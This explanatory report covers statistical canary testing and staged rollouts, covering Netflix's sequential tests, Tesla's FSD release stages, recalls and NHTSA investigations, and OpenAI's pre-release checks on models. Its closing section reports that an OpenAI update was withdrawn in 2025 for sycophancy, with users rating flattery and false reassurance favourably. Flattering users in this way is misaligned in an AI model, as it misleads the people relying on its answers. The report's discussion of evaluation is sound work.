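Medical researchers met this problem when they began checking clinical trials before the trials ended. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe a two-page note in which the statistician Klim McPherson tabulated the false-alarm rates. Looking ten times at a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raises the true rate to about 19%. *Sequential Analysis* gives results for other numbers of looks, taken from earlier work by McPherson, Peter Armitage and a colleague.

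| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | about 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten separate tests on fresh data would give a false alarm about 40% of the time. The figure for ten looks is lower because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. But the figure rises with each further look and reaches 100% if the test continues indefinitely, so an engineer who keeps checking a harmless canary will eventually get a false alarm.

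*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers repeatedly ran Kayenta's tests, which were designed to be run once, during a canary because they wanted to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues simulated the effect with 100 pairs of identical data streams, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of values and stopping at 5,000. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 cases, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so in 64.

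The developers had good reason to look early, because waiting exposes more users to a possible fault. If a team needs only a few looks, it can schedule them and use a stricter threshold at each one. McPherson calculated that ten looks, each at a significance level of 1.07%, keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This suits a percentage rollout in which engineers make one decision at the end of each stage, but not a system that checks the canary every few seconds.

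### Tests that allow continuous checking

A sequential test lets engineers check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, while keeping the overall rate of false alarms below a chosen limit. Johari and colleagues build one from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data if the versions differ by a given amount, divided by the probability of the same data if the versions don't differ. Because the true difference is unknown, they average the ratio over a range of plausible differences. The average starts at 1, rises when the data favour a difference and falls when they favour no difference. For a false-alarm limit of α, engineers conclude that the versions differ when the average reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

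The threshold works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to make money in a fair game. If the versions are identical, the average ratio's expected value after the next request equals its current value. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would finish with more than £1 on average, and the game would not be fair. So the chance that a harmless canary ever crosses the threshold is at most 5%, even if engineers check after every request.

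Johari and colleagues turn this into an "always valid" p-value that engineers can check at any time. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. With the always-valid version, if there is no real difference, the chance of stopping at a p-value of *s* or below is at most *s*, whatever rule the engineers use to decide when to stop.

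This freedom sometimes requires a longer test. Johari and colleagues compared the method with conventional tests on more than 40,000 past experiments from a commercial testing platform. When the conventional test's sample size was exactly right for the true difference, the sequential test was sometimes shorter but could need two to three times as much data. When the sample size was based on a guess that was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually needed much less data. The second case is closer to a canary release, where engineers have little idea how large a fault will be. However, the researchers all had ties to Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, and they estimated the true differences from the same noisy experiments.

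Lindon and colleagues developed a different sequential test for Netflix because they thought comparing averages would miss important faults. One of Netflix's main measurements is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A new version could make the longest delays much worse without changing the average. Viewers with slow connections already wait longest, and an extra second is more likely to make one of them cancel than to bother someone whose video starts instantly.

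Their test compares the whole distribution of delays. For every possible delay, it estimates the share of videos that start within that time and draws a band of uncertainty around the estimate. If the bands for the two versions separate anywhere, the test declares a difference. For a test that engineers use only once, the band extends above and below the estimate by

√[ln(2/α) / (2*n*)],

where *n* is the number of videos. For a test that they can check continuously, Lindon and colleagues use

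0.85 × √[(ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n*],

a result from the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas. After 1,000 videos and with α at 5%, the first formula gives 4.3 percentage points and the second 8.7. The continuous test therefore needs about four times as much data for the same precision. On the simulated data that caused 57 and 64 false alarms in the conventional tests, it caused none.

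At Netflix's scale, the wider band didn't prevent quick detection. In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, when the engineers knew only that the median had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. The authors say their previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and they don't show how many smaller faults the test missed.

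A sequential test can reject a canary quickly, but approving one takes longer. If the canary and the control don't differ, the basic test never ends. Lindon and colleagues therefore let developers choose a difference too small to matter, and the test approves the canary once it can rule out any larger difference. By their formula, ruling out a difference of two percentage points anywhere in the distribution, at the 5% level, takes at least 82,000 measurements from each version. Netflix can collect these quickly for a popular device but not for a rare one. Over a long test, changes in viewing habits begin to violate the method's assumptions.

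Adobe has also adopted continuous tests for its customers' experiments. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) gives a reason similar to Netflix's, which is that many users of such platforms have little experience with statistics and powerful tools can mislead them.

### How many measurements to use

Sequential tests correct for checking one measurement repeatedly, but checking many measurements also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a canary has to pass 12 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release will fail 46% of the time. With 100 checks, it will almost never pass. This strongly supports Google's advice to use perhaps a dozen measurements or fewer.

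A team can limit false alarms from multiple checks by making each check stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks, so 12 checks would each use a level of about 0.4%. Johari and colleagues prove that this also works with always-valid p-values. However, each added check, even an unimportant one, makes the others less sensitive. With 12 checks, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 75,000 requests in each group instead of 43,000.

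Davidovič and Beyer recommend comparing a few measurements that stay steady when the service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't, but they found that such measurements are surprisingly rare. Most of what a large program records is useful only for investigating a particular problem, and including it in the canary comparison gives poor results. A reliability target for the whole service may not help either, because a small component can fail completely without having much effect on the total. Spinnaker's developers suggest covering response times, errors and saturation, which is how close the service is to its capacity.

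Some measurements can mislead unless they are read alongside another. Netflix can record the starting delay only for videos that start, so if a new version made the slowest videos fail, the average delay would improve. Netflix also counts successful starts, which would drop in this case. Missing data can mislead too, because a program that crashes before reporting an error may appear to have none. Kayenta lets engineers specify that a measurement must have data, and Spinnaker's judge then gives it a special failing label if the data don't arrive.

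### Hard limits and relative limits

A rollback trigger is a preset condition that stops or reverses a rollout. It can use a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 2%, or a relative limit, such as an error rate 20% above the control's.

A relative limit compares the canary's error rate with the control's, which allows for problems that affect both groups. If a network fault causes 3% of all requests to fail, a fixed limit of 2% would trigger a rollback of the new version, while a relative limit would not. Teams still need a fixed limit in case both versions are equally bad.

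Relative limits work badly when the normal value is close to zero, as Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge. Suppose a service normally fails one request in 10,000, and a team sets its rollout tool to reverse any release that doubles the rate. After 10,000 requests, a harmless canary has about a 26% chance of having two or more errors and triggering a rollback. The team could also require a minimum number of errors or a minimum difference in percentage points. A statistical test alone wouldn't be enough on a very large service, because a highly significant difference can still be too small for any user to notice.

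The following triggers would suit the service in the earlier table, which normally fails 1% of requests and sends 5% of all requests to the canary. The numbers are illustrative, and a team would need to adjust them using its own past releases.

| What the monitoring system finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Ten of the canary's last 100 requests failed | The rollout tool rolls back at once |
| A sequential test finds more errors in the canary, and the difference is at least 0.2 percentage points | The tool rolls back |
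| Errors rise sharply in both groups after the canary starts | The tool rolls back and calls an engineer |
| The canary is slower, but errors are steady | The tool pauses the rollout, and the release's owner decides |
| Data from the canary stop arriving | The tool pauses the rollout, then rolls back if they haven't returned after 15 minutes |

A version that failed one request in five would reach the first limit after about 13 minutes on average. A healthy version has less than a one in ten million chance of failing ten of any given 100 requests, so the tool doesn't need to wait for a comparison with the control. The third trigger is a precaution in case the canary has damaged data that both groups use.

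### When to involve a person

A system should roll back a release automatically when the evidence is clear, the damage is growing and a mistaken rollback would do little harm. Crashes and failed requests usually meet these conditions. Davidovič and Beyer note that a false alarm from a canary is much less disruptive than one from an ordinary monitoring system, which may wake an engineer at night. A canary's false alarm typically only pauses or reverses a release, and engineers can investigate later.

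False alarms are still a problem at Google's scale. If CAS wrongly failed 1% of releases, it would stop 1,000 good ones for every 100,000 it judged. Google has also had incidents in which users distrusted a failing verdict and released a broken version. The CAS team responded by adding explanations that don't require knowledge of statistics. A team could also require anyone who overrides a failure to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, which takes a few minutes and leaves a record.

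People are more useful when the decision involves a trade-off. A program can establish that a new version is 10% slower, but not whether better answers are worth the delay. It also can't tell whether rolling back would be worse than continuing, for example because it would reopen a security hole that the new version closes. Engineers should identify such releases beforehand and set the tool to pause them and call somebody, because an automatic rollback would happen before anyone could object.

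If the person called doesn't respond by a set deadline, say 20 minutes, the tool should by default either roll back the release or hold it at its current stage, but not advance it to the next one. Holding is suitable for a small slowdown, but it is a poor default for a fault that may be harming users, because they would remain exposed until somebody responded, and a later rollback might not undo the harm.

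Davidovich and Chamley suggest handing over control gradually. A team can first run the analysis alongside its normal releases without acting on the verdicts, or have a person confirm each verdict, as Waze did. If the verdicts prove reliable, the team can remove the person. It should count the bad releases that passed as well as the good ones that failed, since an analysis that approved everything would never fail a good release and might seem to work well.

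## How Tesla stages driving software, and what the stages caught and missed

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while the driver watches and is ready to take over. The company improves it with over-the-air (wireless) updates. A new version normally goes to employees first, then to an early access group of selected owners, then to other customers in larger and larger waves. Online services stage their releases in much the same way, but Tesla relies on a human driver to catch the new version's mistakes, which can injure people.

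### The first pilot

Tesla released the city-street version of FSD to a small group in October 2020. Five months later, its staff described the pilot in a call with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to a DMV official's notes, published in *Public Records Act Request* (2021), the pilot had 824 cars on 9 March 2021. Employees had 753 of them and other people had 71. The drivers lived in 37 states, though most were in California, and they had driven more than 153,000 miles with the feature on.

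Tesla told the California DMV that its own team tested updates every day before customers received them. During the pilot, Tesla recorded failures and each time the feature switched off, and staff labelled the video of each event. Participants could also comment by email or letter. The company had phoned every participant to explain the software's limits, but it was about to double the pilot to roughly 1,600 cars and planned to send the new participants a video instead. Any further expansion would need the agreement of Elon Musk, the chief executive. The notes mention no error rate or other target that the software had to meet before the next stage.

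A pilot of this size can find common mistakes but provides almost no evidence about crashes. Tesla estimates that American drivers average about 699,000 miles between major collisions (those that set off an airbag), according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). At that rate, 153,000 miles would produce about 0.2 major collisions, so most groups of drivers covering that distance would have had none, with or without FSD.

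Much larger groups have the same problem. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles driven with FSD on. If a new version doubled that rate, Tesla would need roughly 120 to 134 million miles on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. An early group of 10,000 cars, each covering 30 miles a day with FSD on, would take 13 to 15 months to drive that far. Tesla therefore has to judge a new version mainly by more frequent events, such as drivers taking over or cars braking hard, and hope that these rise and fall with crashes.

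### How Tesla chooses the early drivers

In March 2021, Tesla told the California DMV that existing participants would refer some of the next drivers. The company would then vet the newcomers using insurance data recorded by their cars. That autumn it let owners request the software from the car's screen and ranked them by a Safety Score out of 100. The score depended on collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and how often the car had shut off Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, because the driver ignored its alerts. Tesla turned these records into a predicted collision rate. The first formula it published was approximately

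score = 115.38 − 22.53 × predicted collisions per million miles.

Tesla predicted 0.68 collisions per million miles for drivers who scored 100 and 1.13, about 65% more, for those who scored 90. In October 2021, Musk announced that version 10.2 would go first to about 1,000 owners with scores of 100, and several days later to those with 99. A year later, Tesla opened the software to any North American owner who had paid for it.

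Starting with careful drivers reduces the danger, but it also makes a new version look safer than it will be later. A software mistake that a careful driver corrects in time may injure somebody when the driver is looking at a phone. The Safety Score measures how people drive when they know Tesla is scoring them, not how well they supervise software for an hour on a dull road.

Some drivers who get updates later supervise the software very badly. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that Canadian police charged a driver who was asleep with FSD on in November 2026. It also cites a news report that had collected 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Musk has said that version 14.3.3 nags drivers less. An update that relaxes the alerts might cause no trouble among attentive early users and still be dangerous for people who rely on the alerts to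 stay awake. Drivers may also take weeks to trust the software enough to stop watching.

The early access group of 2026 consisted of influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. Influencers probably test the software on difficult routes and describe faults in detail, but they may hesitate to criticise a company that gives them new versions early. In October 2021, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to Tesla about confidentiality agreements that allegedly discouraged participants from sharing unfavourable material about the software.

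Even if Tesla randomly chose which members of this group got a new version, the results would apply only to drivers like them. Tesla's published figures compare FSD with manual driving, not with earlier versions of FSD, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the comparison group. Teslarati points out that FSD appears to have about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer than Teslas driven manually with automatic emergency braking and similar features active.

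Outsiders know the order of Tesla's releases mostly from posts by its executives. Tesla does not routinely publish the number of cars in each wave, so estimates come from fleet trackers such as TeslaFi, which logs data from its subscribers' cars and counts the software versions installed on them. People who pay to log their car's data are likely to be enthusiasts, and many probably want updates early, so a version found on 10% of subscribers' cars could be on a much smaller share of all Teslas.

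### The version 14 releases of 2026

In spring 2026, Musk said that FSD version 14.3, which had a much larger neural network, was in an employee beta and might reach more people by the end of the week, according to Quartz. The release was for cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer driving computer. A few days of employee testing would probably expose a version that often stopped for no reason, but would be much less likely to reveal a mistake that happens once in 100,000 miles, unless employees drove a great deal.

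Owners with the older Hardware 3 computer had received no major FSD update since early 2025. Tesla made version 14 Lite for them by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. At the end of June 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, announced that early access customers were receiving the update. Electrek reported that he expected a wider release over the following weeks.

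On 21 July, Elluswamy wrote that a later build, 2026.20.6.10, was "likely going to wide release". Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla HW3 FSD v14 Lite 'likely' headed to wide release*, reports that he was replying to an owner who had driven more than 100 miles with the build and praised it, but noticed an apparent turn-signal bug. The early group had first received version 14 Lite about three weeks earlier, as build 2026.20.5.1. The group's experience with that build is only partly relevant to the later one, because any change between them could have introduced a new fault.

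Alvarez also mentions a 2020 Model 3 that crossed the United States on version 14 Lite, covering 5,000 miles without the driver steering, braking or accelerating. The trip is impressive but limited evidence of reliability, because even if those miles were typical, a system that needed help once every 1,700 miles on average would have about a 5% chance of covering 5,000 miles without any. Tesla's engineer told the California DMV in 2021 that a higher level of automation would require roughly one or two million miles between driver interventions. Demonstrating even the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention.

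After the release, some owners reported that their Hardware 3 computers overheated or failed. OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the failures to a model too demanding for the old computer. This is plausible because the new software may well make the processor work harder. But the entry gives no failure rate, and by its own account some of the hardware problems began before the update.

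There are about four million Hardware 3 cars, some seven years old, and the release came in summer. If 1% of the computers failed in a normal year, about 3,300 would fail in a typical month, and many owners would blame an update they had just installed. Tesla could settle whether the update was responsible by comparing failure rates over the same weeks in similar cars with and without version 14 Lite. Unless it publishes that comparison, the reports justify an investigation but don't establish that the update damaged the computers.

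### Three recalls

Tesla has described several faulty or unlawful releases in the recall reports that carmakers must file with the regulator, NHTSA. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers a function that let cars roll through stop signs, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers false emergency braking, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers a delayed image from the rear camera. The release with the camera fault did not involve FSD, but Tesla sent it through the same wireless update system.

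| Release | Cars recalled | Reports that Tesla had received | What led Tesla to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rolling stop", October 2020 | 53,822 | None | Two meetings with NHTSA |
| FSD Beta 10.3, October 2021 | 11,728 | 39 from customers | Complaints the morning after release |
| Version 2026.8.6, April 2026 | 218,868 | 27 warranty claims and 2 field reports | A fault in an engineering car |

Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from any of the three.

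#### Version 10.3

Tesla sent version 10.3 to the early access group late on Saturday, 23 October 2021. It had a fault that appeared when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which cameras monitor its surroundings while it is parked, or from a similar standby mode. One of the two driving chips had been in a low-power state, and the new software interrupted communication between them. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles. This caused false collision warnings and, in some cars, sudden emergency braking.

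Complaints began on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By the evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the corrected version or a later one by 12 November.

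The early access stage kept the fault from reaching Tesla's other customers, and the company reacted quickly, but the first stage was larger than it needed to be. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. If each report came from a different car, starting with 1,000 similar cars would have given Tesla about a 96% chance of receiving at least one report, compared with 28% for 100 cars. Running the update on 1,000 cars for a night first would therefore probably have spared the other 10,000, provided that somebody was ready to act on a single report.

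Tesla's account begins with customers' complaints and mentions no automatic alarm. Emergency braking would make a good rollback trigger because it is rare and easy for a car to record. A system that compared emergency braking events per mile on the new and old versions could have stopped the installation while most owners were asleep, if enough updated cars had already been driving.

The withdrawal also left some owners without emergency braking, which prevents crashes when it works properly, until they received the corrected software. A web service can usually return users to the old version without removing anything they had before the update, but for at least some cars, Tesla had to choose between emergency braking that sometimes activated for no reason and no emergency braking.

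#### Version 2026.8.6

On 10 April 2026, Tesla's engineers learned that the rear camera image had appeared late in one of its engineering cars. After a car with Hardware 3 woke up, the image could take up to 11 seconds to appear on the central display. A driver who shifted into reverse during that time saw a blank screen. Tesla halted the release the same day and sent customers a correction on 11 April, before it knew how many cars the fault affected.

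Tesla found the fault in an engineering car after the version had already reached customers' cars. The eventual recall covered 218,868 vehicles, which NHTSA defines as certain Hardware 3 cars that were running or had run the affected software. The engineering car helped Tesla stop the release from spreading further, but finding the fault before any customer got the update would have been more useful.

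Customers rarely reported this fault. By 1 May, Tesla had found only 29 warranty claims and field reports that might relate to it, or about one for every 7,500 cars. Few people reverse immediately after waking a car, and somebody who sees a blank screen for a few seconds may assume it's a momentary glitch. At that rate, even 1,000 early owners would probably have reported nothing.

For rearview camera delays, a fixed limit works better than waiting for complaints. US law requires the image to appear within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. Tesla could time this automatically on every combination of hardware and software before release, and again in the first customer cars to receive the update. It would need to analyse Hardware 3 results separately, because averaging them with results from newer computers could hide the delay.

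Correcting the fault was much easier than detecting it. No owner needed to visit a garage, and by the time Tesla filed its report on 4 May, more than 99.92% of the affected cars had the new software, leaving at most about 175 without it.

#### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave its first FSD testers a setting that let the car pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping fully. The car did this only if the driver had enabled the setting, the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was sufficient, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

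Tesla met NHTSA about the rolling-stop function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The update to disable the function was due to begin in early February. Tesla had received no warranty claims or field reports about the function in the 15 months since its release. Drivers had little reason to complain, because many people roll through empty junctions themselves, and these drivers had chosen the setting and the car did what they wanted.

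Tesla already knew that the software made rolling stops, so more testers would not have made the problem easier to find. The number of participants had grown from hundreds to tens of thousands. The disagreement was over whether the software should make rolling stops. A comparison between versions would have shown more of them on the new one, but its designers would have considered this a success. The only people likely to object were pedestrians and other drivers, who were not part of Tesla's feedback system.

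Tesla could have caught this before release by asking someone outside the development team to check each intended behaviour against traffic law. Staging helps reveal what software does on real roads, but it can't correct a wrong decision about what the software should do, especially if users like the result.

### Why an over-the-air fix can still be a recall

Under US law, a recall is a formal process that begins when a carmaker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. The maker must then tell NHTSA, notify owners and fix the problem free of charge. The fix can be a wireless update, so a recall doesn't always require a trip to a garage. The maker's legal duty is the same whether the remedy is a new brake pipe or new code, because it depends on the danger or the violation.

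Carmakers generally have five working days to report this determination. Tesla decided on the rear-camera recall on Monday, 27 April 2026 and filed the report the following Monday, although nearly every car already had the correction. It also planned to notify its service centres and send letters to owners. In 2023, Musk said it was wrong to call an over-the-air update a recall. He has a point about the word, since owners may think they have to do something when an update has already fixed the car.

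The recall process also gives owners a description of the risk and creates a public record of the affected cars, the cause and the remedy. It lets NHTSA check whether the fix works and whether the maker waited too long. Without the recall reports, people outside Tesla might know that version 10.3 disappeared overnight, but not that it affected 11,728 cars or that the cause was two chips losing contact.

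In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. On 12 October, NHTSA asked the company to explain why and said that an update that corrects a safety defect requires a recall. Tesla released version 10.3 on 23 October and decided on a recall within three days.

The difficult cases are updates that simply make the software drive better. Every new version of FSD presumably corrects some mistakes, and treating each small improvement as a recall would be impractical. But if a company can call any repair an improvement, the duty to report defects becomes almost meaningless. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to list every change related to traffic violations, state whether it intended to file a recall for each one, and give its technical or legal reasons if it did not.

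### Traffic violations and poor visibility

That request is part of investigation PE25012, which NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025 into FSD breaking traffic laws. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. At the start, the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of these cars appear to have stopped first. Other reports describe cars crossing into oncoming lanes or going straight on from a lane marked for turning.

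Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A small early group can easily miss a local fault, because perhaps none of its members uses that road. Somebody will once millions of cars have the software, but by then it has been fully released. Fixing the problem at one junction also doesn't show whether the software would make the same mistake at a similar one.

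NHTSA had raised some of this behaviour earlier. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could go straight from turn-only lanes, pass stop signs without stopping fully and enter junctions on a yellow light without due caution. Some of the newer reports also concern turn-only lanes. Tesla has rewritten much of the software since the recall, so these reports don't prove that the 2023 remedy failed. But an old type of mistake can return in a new version, so Tesla should keep testing for it after the recall is complete.

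By 3 December 2025, complaints to NHTSA had risen from 44 to 62, and it also had 18 media and crash reports. It asked Tesla for the software version involved in each incident and the distance driven each month with FSD on and off. In January, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for the usage and mileage figures from 19 January to 23 February. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Many drivers involved in accidents say the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

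A second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust that obscure the cameras' view. NHTSA opened it as PE24031 in October 2024 after four crashes, and on 18 March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the more detailed stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and examines whether FSD can detect when its cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026).

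Tesla had already updated the warning system. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's preliminary finding that both the original and updated versions raise concerns. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to recognise the poor conditions or warned the driver only immediately before impact. If this is right, the update did not fully fix the problem. An early group in California could easily miss such a failure if the weather was mostly clear during the test.

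By July, the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* also reports. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", since Tesla had stopped using radar in favour of cameras in 2021. It also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company's documents use frequently, and whether Tesla had compared the performance of different versions, requesting any such comparisons. Tesla evidently does some of the analysis that a canary release requires, but outsiders can't judge how well, or whether a bad result would stop a release.

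Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. Neither EA26002 nor PE25012 appears to have led to a recall by December 2026. Both were still investigations as of their latest published updates, so the alleged defects remain unproven.

The crash data are also incomplete. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) began an audit of reports that Tesla had submitted late. Some of the crashes had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla sometimes receives no data from a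 crash, so its reports could omit some of the most serious ones.

These gaps matter for a staged release because a version whose crash reports arrive months late will look safe when Tesla decides whether to send it to more cars. They also hinder outside researchers. After a fatal crash in Florida on 30 September 2026, Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD had been active but withheld the software version as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*. Without the version, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell whether crashes cluster around a particular update.

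### People who did not agree to take part

Early versions of FSD endanger pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to the risk, as well as the owners who accepted a warning and agreed to supervise the car. If version 10.3 had caused a crash, for example, the driver behind might well have run into the Tesla when it braked suddenly.

In December 2021, Lena Gonzalez, chair of the California Senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether the beta trials endangered the public. She had seen videos in which only quick action by the driver seemed to prevent a collision, but she acknowledged that she did not know whether the videos were authentic or how safe the software was overall (Gonzalez, 2021, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*).

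Musk had already given Tesla's main defence when he announced the withdrawal of version 10.3. He wrote that Tesla was running a public beta because internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition. He was clearly right about the limits of internal testing, since no test track contains every badly painted junction in America. A carmaker that refused to use public roads would discover many faults only after the full release. Other road users don't consent to learner drivers either, but society accepts the risk because there is no other practical way to learn.

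However, this argument only justifies some testing on public roads, not testing by ordinary customers or sending a version to nearly 12,000 cars on the same night. The fault in version 10.3 occurred when cars woke from a common parking mode, and engineers reproduced it within a day. A modest internal fleet, parked overnight with Sentry Mode on, would have had a good chance of finding it. The argument is much stronger for the failures at a particular junction in Maryland.

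Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California need permits. Tesla avoided this requirement by classifying FSD as Level 2, which means the driver remains responsible and must supervise constantly. It told the California DMV that it would apply for permits if it developed a higher level of automation. The department accepted this but warned that public misunderstanding of the technology's limits could have "tragic consequences". The classification makes sense if drivers do supervise, but it gives other people little protection if drivers fall asleep.

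Tesla now also tests some software in cars it operates itself. By September 2026, it had used early versions of FSD 15 in some of its robotaxis before offering the software to owners, according to Teslarati. This gives Tesla more control over where and when a new version drives, though other road users still haven't consented to the testing. On 9 October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis sped in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three social media reports and no crashes, and does not link the allegation to version 15.

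China has placed tighter limits on the use of customers' cars for testing. A government notice in February 2025 required carmakers to register software updates with the authorities before sending them out. After the industry ministry met representatives of nearly 60 companies on 16 April, Reuters reported that carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval, and would have to test each update thoroughly before sending it out. They might still be able to release an approved update in stages.

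European countries also require approval before customers can use FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it on 10 April 2026, and Denmark recognised that approval in June after its own review, as Teslarati reports. UN rules that apply in Europe also require carmakers to have an approved process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects the car's approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually intervenes only after it suspects a defect.

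Requiring approval in advance might have kept the rolling-stop feature from reaching any customers, because a regulator could have objected to the written description. It would have helped less with version 10.3, because Tesla itself did not know about the fault. It could also delay fixes. Tesla replaced version 10.3 in about a day and a half, which would have been impossible if a regulator needed a week to examine every update. Regulators could avoid this delay by letting carmakers return cars to an already approved version at once and requiring a new review only for software that customers have never used.

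## Staging a model update at an AI developer

A driver can often see when Tesla's driving software makes a mistake and take over, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not know that the answer is wrong. AI developers can't count on users to notice faults, so they check a new model in several ways before most people receive it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has publicly described many of these checks.

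### What each step can find

The table lists steps that OpenAI has described, roughly in order. Not every update goes through all of them.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Worse results in maths, coding and other tested skills | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert spot checks | An odd tone or manner | Rare faults |
| Safety evaluations | Willingness to help with dangerous requests | How often failures would occur in ordinary use |
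| Replay of past conversations | How often known faults would occur in ordinary use | Users' reactions, and very rare faults |
| Employee use | Faults in long, real tasks | Problems among people who use the model differently |
| Opt-in test group | Detailed complaints from outside the company | Faults that volunteers don't encounter or don't mind |
| Small A/B test | Whether users like the new version | Harm that users like or don't notice |
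| Widening share of users | Faults too rare or local for a small group | Slow harm, if the share rises quickly |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked model updates before release at the time. The company ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, mainly to track progress. If a model might be more capable than earlier ones, the company tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. People inside and outside the company also tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which is known as red teaming.

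OpenAI then gave a promising model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measurements show whether people like a model, so the experiment worked better as a product test than as a canary. They can reveal faults that annoy users, such as error messages, but users may give a thumbs-up to flattery or false reassurance.

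In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that had passed these checks and had to withdraw it within days. The company then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was its experts' impressions.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since added a way to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use before any user receives it. In December 2025, Marcus Williams and two colleagues at the company published a post on evaluations built from production traffic (the messages people send). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of the method on about 1.3 million past conversations.

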